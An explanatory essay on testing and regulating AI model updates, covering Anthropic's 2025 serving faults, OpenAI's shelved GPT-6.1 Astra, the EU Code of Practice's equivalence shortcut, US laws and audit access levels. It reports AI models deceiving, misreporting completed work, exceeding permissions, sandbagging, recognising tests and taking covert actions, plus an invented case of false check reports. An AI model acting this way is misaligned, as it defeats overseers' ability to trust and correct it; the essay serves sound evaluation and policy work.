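1. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
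2. From August 25, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. An answer in English might suddenly include a Thai word.
3. In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug that could discard the likeliest token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed it because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem.

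Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and fixed the routing fault on September 4, but the fix didn't reach every platform until September 18. The third fault was especially hard to diagnose, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

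Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. If a request sent to the wrong server were 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average success rate would fall by only 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by only 1.6 points with 16% affected.

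Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

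The weights were fine, so an auditor inspecting them would have found nothing wrong. Only tests sent through the live service could reach these faults, and even those could miss them. If the routing was independent for each request, a monitor sending 15 requests a day in early August had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server on any given day. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

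Similar problems returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company investigated complaints for about a month and traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. It had fixed them all by April 20. The API was unaffected, so a monitor watching only the API would have missed the problem. Such a monitor could also miss changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt.

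### An update that tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent. Jain said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

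The model had improved in other ways. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. An approver who looked only at how many tasks the model completed could have seen its willingness to exceed its permissions as progress.

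Much less is public about the tests. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name them. The coverage also gives no scores, sample sizes or pass marks. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether OpenAI needed more than the model's actions and written reports to find the problem.

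OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes tests of whether the predecessor respects warnings and whether it deceives users about its coding work or a broken search tool. It also covers a simulation of the company's internal coding traffic and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These tests address the same kinds of fault that Jain described, so the two unnamed evaluations may well be among them.

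OpenAI has changed how it uses such tests since the GPT-4o update. In May 2025, it said that its tests for deception mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block launches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that the company will act on a bad result, but not how often the tests miss a dangerous update. Because customers never used this update, it's also unknown whether it would have done harm.

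The standard itself is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so similar scores may hide worse behaviour in real use. Without the results for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had reduced the reporting problem by November or had decided to accept it.

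## What current rules require when a model is updated

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra by a standard it had set itself. Rules in the EU and the US now apply to releases like these, but most require the developer to explain its decision without specifying which tests to run. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to specifying a distinguisher, because it defines when a new model is similar enough to an already assessed one that the developer can skip some of the checks.

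The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives these developers a voluntary way to show compliance. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents.

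The Code came out on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which mentioned no amendment in September 2026. The experts who led the drafting had asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI only the safety chapter, and Meta none of it, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

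### When an update needs a new assessment

A signatory to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them (partly by testing the model), decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It must repeat the process if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the signatory made the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

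A lot depends on the word "materially", which the developer is the first to interpret. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. Results on a fixed prompt set may therefore determine whether anyone looks at an update more closely. If a developer misjudged an update, as OpenAI misjudged its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could conclude that no new assessment was necessary.

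The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. The developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

### What counts as a safe reference model

The equivalence rule is in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter. It applies to one risk at a time, so an update could count as equivalent for biological weapons but not for hacking. The older model is a "safe reference model" for a risk if it meets three conditions:

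1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or the developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same about anyone else's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. This will usually rule out a competitor's closed model.

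A developer might also make a separate argument, which officials call "marginal risk", that its model adds little risk because rivals already sell something as dangerous. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said that developers could use this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

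The first condition's exception for older models could matter a good deal. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. Because of the exception, all three meet the first condition without a full assessment under the Code. They still have to meet the third condition, and later evidence may count against them. For example, o3 took covert actions in joint tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and the Code doesn't settle whether those are reasonable grounds to disqualify it as a reference for loss of control.

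The exception will matter less as models improve, because an update that scores materially higher than its reference doesn't qualify, and a new flagship model will generally score higher than one from mid-2025. A smaller, cheaper model might not, and its developer could then compare it with a model that never went through the Code's full process.

### The three conditions for equivalence

The updated model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if it meets three more conditions:

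1. After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

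Only the second condition specifies a test. That test is a light-weight benchmark, which is normally a fixed set of prompts, the lowest of the five levels. The first and third conditions depend on the developer's judgement and existing knowledge.

The test also passes any update that scores lower than its predecessor, which makes sense if the score reflects what the model can really do. But Cedar, the model that hid its abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, would have passed easily against the Llama model it came from. The test would also miss an update that is no more capable than its predecessor but more willing to deceive, unless one of the benchmarks measures deception.

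Requiring *all* the scores to be no higher can fail an update that is exactly as capable as its reference, because such an update will come out ahead on about half the benchmarks by chance. If the developer uses ten independent benchmarks and ignores any lead of up to one standard error, the update will still exceed that margin on at least one benchmark about 82% of the time. With a margin of two standard errors, this falls to about 21%, but an update that really is one standard error better on a benchmark will stay within the margin on that benchmark 84% of the time. Using fewer benchmarks also makes the requirement easier to meet.

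The Code partly guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. Taking that requirement seriously requires a lot of data. If both models answer 60% of 200 questions correctly, a real increase of up to 8 percentage points is still possible at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out an increase of more than 2 points, the developer would need about 3,200 questions per model, even if the scores were again equal. The Code gives no figure for either the negligible margin of error or the safety margin, so a developer could apply a rule close to the strict one that Zhang and colleagues studied, or one much closer to the lenient one.

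The third condition is lenient in a different way, because it concerns *known* differences. A developer can't claim equivalence if it fine-tunes both versions and finds that the new one picks up a dangerous skill much faster, but it has nothing to disclose if it never runs the experiment. This gives developers a reason not to run it, although the duty to consider other "reasonable grounds" should stop them from ignoring obvious warning signs.

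The benchmark condition may be stricter than it looks. The developer must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which requires state-of-the-art evaluations that follow Appendix 3, and Appendix 3 includes fine-tuning among its methods for bringing out a model's abilities. On a strict reading, the developer would have to make a serious effort to bring out both models' abilities before comparing their scores. On a looser reading, "light-weight" means an ordinary automated run is enough. The looser reading fits the purpose of a shortcut better, but the strict one would catch more models like Cedar.

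### What the status removes

An equivalent model escapes four requirements, which mostly concern outsiders:

| Requirement | Other models | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators test the model in the full assessment | Yes, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | No |
| Independent evaluators get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No |
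| The AI Office gets an updated report at least every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the model is equivalent for every identified risk |
| The developer publishes a summary of its report | Where needed to assess or reduce the risks | No |
| The AI Office gets a report on release | Yes | Yes, including a justification of the status |
| The developer reports serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

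If all of a developer's models have the status, it also doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

The list doesn't mention the developer's own testing. In principle, an equivalent model still needs internal evaluations, but the Code lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so it is unclear how much new testing a minor update needs. The loss of outside testing is clearer, and it matters because the developer both benefits from the exemption and decides whether the model qualifies.

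Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The Code requires less than proof. A developer may consider a model similarly safe if the developer foresees no new scenario, finds no meaningful rise on the benchmarks and knows of no worrying difference. Applying this test can take a lot of judgement. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on virology, so to consider Opus 5 similarly safe, a developer would have to treat the difference as measurement error or as too small to matter.

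### What a full assessment calls for

The standards for a full assessment cover all five levels of test but don't make every level compulsory. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of missing an ability or of being misled by sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It lists fine-tuning as one possible method, along with prompt engineering, better tools and more computing power. At a minimum, the developer's elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The case for a fine-tuning test is therefore strongest when attackers could realistically fine-tune the model.

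Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires the developer to test how well a model's safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (finding prompts that get around the safeguards). The depth of testing depends on how much the developer relies on those safeguards to judge the risk acceptable.

Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. (Gradients measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result.) Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a developer can't withhold activations simply because it prefers to, but someone still has to show that a particular evaluation needs them.

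The appendix also addresses some practical problems found in blinded audits. Teams must have enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. In 20 days, a team of four working eight-hour days would have 640 hours, while the blue team in the sandbagging contest had 240.

Independent evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access, but only if the developer has to bring them in. That requirement doesn't apply when an update counts as equivalent, so evaluators are no longer entitled to activations, gradients and logits before release. Separate access after release, which also isn't required for an equivalent model, covers text, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't list activations or logits as part of access after release.

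A developer whose update doesn't count as equivalent may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it starts searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### How the reference limits drift

The Code limits drift over a series of small updates by requiring a reference model that has completed the full assessment or was already on the market in July 2025, so the twentieth update has to match the same reference model as the first.

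This works only if a model that passed as equivalent can't become the next reference. The Code doesn't state this outright, but it refers to equivalent models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that they haven't completed it and so don't qualify as references. A developer that wants to use a newer model as the reference would have to assess it fully, including with independent evaluators if it can find them.

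The fixed reference limits drift only in properties the developer measures or knows about. Over twenty updates, a model could stay below the same benchmark scores while becoming steadily easier to fine-tune for harmful purposes.

If the reference turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer doesn't have to withdraw updates solely because they relied on that reference, but it must act if it finds that their risks are unacceptable.

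### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, but doesn't prescribe any of the five levels.

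The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, the AI Office will probably have to accept many equivalence claims on the developer's word, or check only a few closely. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 similarly complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

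The Code requires a signatory to justify an equivalence claim in its Model Report, keep track of its key decisions, and explain them to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office can't see some of the most important choices, such as what a developer accepts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing, but these requirements give it more information about them than that suggests. However, the AI Office has to ask for the explanations, and recording why a developer chose a weak test doesn't make the test stronger.

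The AI Office is also working on the question of who may carry out outside evaluations. In October 2026, it published the European Commission workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which covers how to score evaluators' skills and independence. Better-qualified evaluators would help when a model is fully assessed, but they wouldn't be involved when an update counted as equivalent.

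### The medical-device comparison

For decades, American regulators have used a similar shortcut for medical devices. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

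The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the devices are equivalent before the new one goes on sale, whereas under the EU Code an AI developer makes that decision itself. But a device cleared this way can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up to a large departure from the original. Critics call this "predicate creep", and the Code's fixed reference protects against it better.

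Software changes too often for manufacturers to file a new application each time, so since 2022 the law has allowed *predetermined change control plans*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A later device that uses this one as its predicate must be compared with the version before the planned changes, which again limits drift. Usama and Qadir similarly propose that a developer declare, before training begins, where behaviour should change.

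Neither 510(k) nor the law on change plans specifies a level of test for language models. But with a change plan, the regulator can examine the proposed tests and reject weak ones before the manufacturer has results to defend.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

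SB 53 therefore requires developers to disclose their threshold but doesn't set one. A company could base it on benchmark scores, the amount of extra training or a fine-tuning test. The law doesn't specify a level of test, and it has no equivalent of the EU's reference model. Its main advantage for outsiders is that they can compare a company's published threshold with what the company does.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, treats substantially modified models in much the same way and also does not specify a level of test. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

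### Federal agreements and deadlines

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also tests versions with reduced safeguards, which can reveal abilities that a finished model's refusals would hide, as in Anthropic's voter-suppression tests. But a tester given such a version doesn't necessarily get logits, activations or permission to fine-tune. The full terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what level of test the agreements guarantee for an update.

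Federal policy in 2026 also includes Executive Order 14409 and a testing framework from August. The framework is voluntary, so a developer can release an update without passing any particular level of test under it.

In the newest commitments, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline determines whether an auditor will be able to fine-tune an updated model or will only read the developer's own test results.

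## Which level of test should an approver require?

Current rules mostly leave developers and auditors to choose the test. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six American companies hiring outside auditors have also set January dates for board reviews. Those reviews can only cover tests that have been run. The four main proposals are light benchmarks for small changes, text-only access as a minimum, access to internals and fine-tuning by default, and access that increases with the confidence sought.

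### Light benchmarks for small changes

Most small updates are probably harmless, and experts who spend weeks testing one have less time for riskier models. A fixed prompt set can be run overnight. Every version gets the same questions, and anyone who has the list can repeat the test.

Heavier requirements soon conflict with the release schedule. *Expanding External Access* suggests its lightest level of outside review for minor updates. At that level, evaluators see only text, but they also get the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training and at least 20 business days. A month has about 21 business days, so a developer with monthly updates would finish one review just as the next update was due. The developer might combine several changes into one large update, which would make any problem harder to trace. It might also hold back fixes that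 users need.

A benchmark can't detect anything its tests don't measure. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Gaming is the easier of these problems to fix. The tester can write new prompts for each update and run them on both versions for a fair comparison, as long as the developer keeps the reference model available. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' prompts without permission. It also suggests adding canary data, distinctive text that can later show whether a model was trained on the test.

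New prompts don't help with risks nobody has thought of, since a new set of biology questions still doesn't test for flattery. Light benchmarks are therefore reasonable for checking known risks but poor for finding new ones.

### Text-only access as a minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. Models that share any one of the first three can still differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who sees only those three can spot obvious flaws but can't tell how the released model will behave. Sending prompts to the trained model gives direct evidence of its behavior. It also reveals few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design.

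Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least this black-box access. They don't consider it sufficient for every purpose, partly because answers alone can't show why a developer made a choice. In one of their examples, Facebook's News Feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, an effect the company didn't detect until 2019. Someone who reviewed the training procedure earlier might have questioned that weighting. A reviewer might likewise have questioned the reward for thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

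With black-box access, an evaluator can run benchmarks, query the model adaptively and do automated red-teaming, and even a week of access can be useful. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, with the service's biological content filter switched off. On fixed tests of expert knowledge, the model was the best or among the best, and it outscored every human expert. Its results on longer agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive.

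Black-box results are not guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are. They were contrasting AI with human recruiters, who can hide their prejudices during an audit, but models can do something similar if they recognise a test, as the experiments that edited o3's reasoning showed. Casper and colleagues add that a finite number of prompts can prove that a failure exists, but not that none exists.

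Cen and Alur's framework offers a partial answer. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that a model complies, missing evidence helps the developer. For example, New York City's law on hiring software requires "statistically significant" bias audits but doesn't specify the presumption. If auditors presume the software is fair, an employer has a reason to hand over as little data as possible.

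Shifting the burden of proof to the developer gives it a reason to provide evidence. This is the strict rule that Zhang and colleagues studied, applied to access to the model. If text-only tests can't show that deception has stayed within tolerance, because the updated model recognises half of them as tests, the developer has to offer deeper access or go without approval. The approver doesn't have to predict exactly how much access each update will need.

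### Internals and fine-tuning by default

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box access even to models that customers can only reach through text. With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. These help the auditor search for harmful prompts, whereas a tester with only text must estimate them from many queries. Attackers can use gradients too, even without a closed model's weights. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a gradient search on an open model.

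White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters conservative and liberal users by agreeing with their politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the activations, the model would have nothing to base the flattery on. But few capable models would pass this test, and failing it would prove little, because a model may represent a user's politics for harmless reasons.

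Apollo Research, writing with the auditing organisation AVERI in May 2026, recommends that outside evaluators get at least the following:

- the model's raw written reasoning
- permission to fine-tune it
- versions with reduced safeguards
- its tools and activations

If a developer can steer its model to treat tests as real situations, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same control. More generally, outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

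Equal access is a modest demand, since it only covers methods the developer already uses. On its own, though, it would reward a developer for never running a fine-tuning test, so the fixed minimum matters more. (Apollo Research conducts such evaluations itself and would benefit from the access.)

Developers worry mainly about theft. *Expanding External Access* notes that log probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct its weights. A fine-tuning test also produces data and methods useful to criminals.

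Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce these risks. Auditors can run their tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. They can also develop a test on a mock model and submit the code to run on the real one. If neither works, they can visit the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors would be bound by confidentiality agreements, as staff are. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

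OpenAI began using such arrangements in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each needs.

Critics say the access is narrower than Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible but agrees that the promise remains unmet.

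The pilot suggests that developers can manage the security risk, at least for a few trusted assessors. Time is a harder constraint. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, and Apollo Research's assessment will last four months. Both are too long to fit between monthly updates.

The blinded audits showed that deeper access may also add little if auditors lack the time or practice to use it well. An approver who requires deeper access should set minimum standards for auditors' time and practice.

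### Access scaled to the confidence sought

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors at each level also have the access given at lower levels. The table gives the paper's January 2026 estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can see | Duration | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
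| AAL-1, limited | Text, written reasoning and logits from several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Weights of all models; training data; any internal system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
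| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; computing hardware; unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 audit might find no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But it could easily miss an ability that takes sophisticated work to bring out, and the auditor has to take the company's statements largely on trust. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 should detect most attempts to conceal something, and AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat.

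The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The other two levels were not yet feasible, and the proposal's dates for reaching them assumed heavy investment soon. OpenAI's pilot has some features of AAL-2, such as months of work and conversations with staff, but each assessor examines only part of what the company does.

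This approach is appealing because a small risk doesn't require an expensive audit. But an approver has to know how risky an update is before choosing a level, and the test is meant to find that out. The levels also describe confidence in a whole company, so they don't directly specify which tests a single update should pass.

The proposal deals with part of this by separating audits from updates. An auditor periodically examines the company in depth and issues a certificate that lists its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings. Automated checks run continuously, and a material change suspends or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. The approver can choose how closely to examine an update based on facts available before testing, such as the kind of training involved and how close the reference model already was to a dangerous ability. But *Frontier AI Auditing*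 says there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. That definition matters as much as the level of test, because a developer could avoid deeper tests by calling every update immaterial.

### Time, money and false alarms

Outside evaluators usually get much less time than any of these proposals assume. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published access times with help from an AI model and checked some of the entries by hand. METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to formally assess that model because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. These were major releases, so minor updates probably get even less time.

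A separate AAL-1 audit of every monthly update would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, roughly as much as a continuous engagement at a much higher level. A developer would therefore do better to keep one auditor all year. An auditor who already knows the systems can also work faster. Money may not be the tightest limit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

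False alarms add up too. If an approver runs four independent tests on each monthly update, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 91% chance of at least one false alarm during the year, even if every update is harmless. Cutting that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per test. Each test would then need roughly two and a half times as many samples to keep the same chance of detecting a real change. Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data in repeated audits also invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

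A solution that takes less work is to run a deeper test when the first test raises an alarm, rather than block the update immediately. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and the first test catches 60% of those with a 5% false-alarm rate, about what Egler and colleagues' agents achieved with one set of tools. It would flag 6 harmful updates and about 50 harmless ones. If the deeper test then catches 90% of the harmful updates it examines and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the approver blocks five or six harmful updates and about one harmless one.

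The other four harmful updates never reach the deeper test, however good it is. To find some of them, the approver could also run the deeper test on a random one in six of the updates that pass the first test. On average, this would catch fewer than one of the four. It would mainly deter developers, since one who had tuned an update to pass the first test couldn't be sure of avoiding the deeper one.

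The deeper test can also be harder to game. A developer can easily teach a model the answers to a known list of questions, but it is much harder to make the model resist fine-tuning with settings the tester chooses, as TamperBench showed.

### Matching the test to the threat

For misuse, the test should give the tester at least as much power as a realistic attacker. If customers can only send text to a hosted model, the main test should be a determined search for harmful prompts, with the product's filters in place. A fine-tuning test is useful as a warning, but it can greatly overstate the risk, as it did for some of the models Che and colleagues tested.

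If customers can fine-tune the model, the approver should judge it by its behaviour after fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access* notes that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for such models and for those with open weights. The tester should use the service customers will use, including any checks on training data, because a dangerous data set that the service reliably rejects is less of a threat.

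An approver should require a harsher test for a model with open weights. Anyone can remove the filters, train the model for as long as they like and combine it with other software, and the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A small update to an open model may therefore need more testing than a large update to a hosted one. If thieves could plausibly steal a hosted model's weights, the approver should require some of the same tests for it.

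Deception by the model itself requires a different approach, because there may be no outside attacker. The approver mainly needs to know whether the model behaves the same way when it believes a test is real, so written reasoning and activations become more important. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. An approver who first sees the model just before public release would be too late to prevent that harm.

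### An illustration: one monthly update

In this invented example, a company hosts a model that customers can use only through text. An outside auditor fully assessed the January version, which serves as the reference model. The June update adds training on spreadsheets and debugging, and the company declares that these are the areas where behaviour should change.

The update also has two side effects that nobody knows about. In 1 of every 500 long coding tasks, the updated model falsely reports that it ran a check, which the January version never does. It also learns hacking more quickly, because many of the new debugging examples involved security flaws.

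**Light benchmarks.** On the first day, the company runs 3,200 new hacking questions on both versions. The update scores 59.5% and the January version 60%, so a true increase of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. Biology and refusal tests also show no worrying change. The update passes, but the benchmarks miss both side effects because they include no long tasks and no training. A fuller review would have followed if an increase of more than 2 points had still been plausible.

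With text-only access, the auditor spends the next week running an automated red-teaming program on both versions and giving each one 1,500 long coding tasks. A program compares every report with the log of commands the model actually ran. The chance of seeing at least one false report is 95%, or 78% if the update recognises half of the tasks as tests and behaves honestly in those. A single confirmed false report should trigger a fuller review, because the January version produced none and dishonesty about completed work could affect many users. This test can't reveal the faster learning.

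**Internals and fine-tuning.** With two more weeks, the auditor can train both versions on a small set of hacking challenges and, as a control, on a harmless skill. Using five learning rates and three random seeds for each version and skill takes 60 short training runs. After training, the update scores 45% on new hacking challenges and the January version 30%. On the harmless skill, they score 52% and 50%, so about 13 points of the 15-point hacking gap are specific to hacking. The auditor also suppresses signs of evaluation awareness in both versions and repeats the coding tasks, which makes the false reports easier to find. These tests could still miss a dangerous ability hidden in both versions, or a skill that nobody chose to train.

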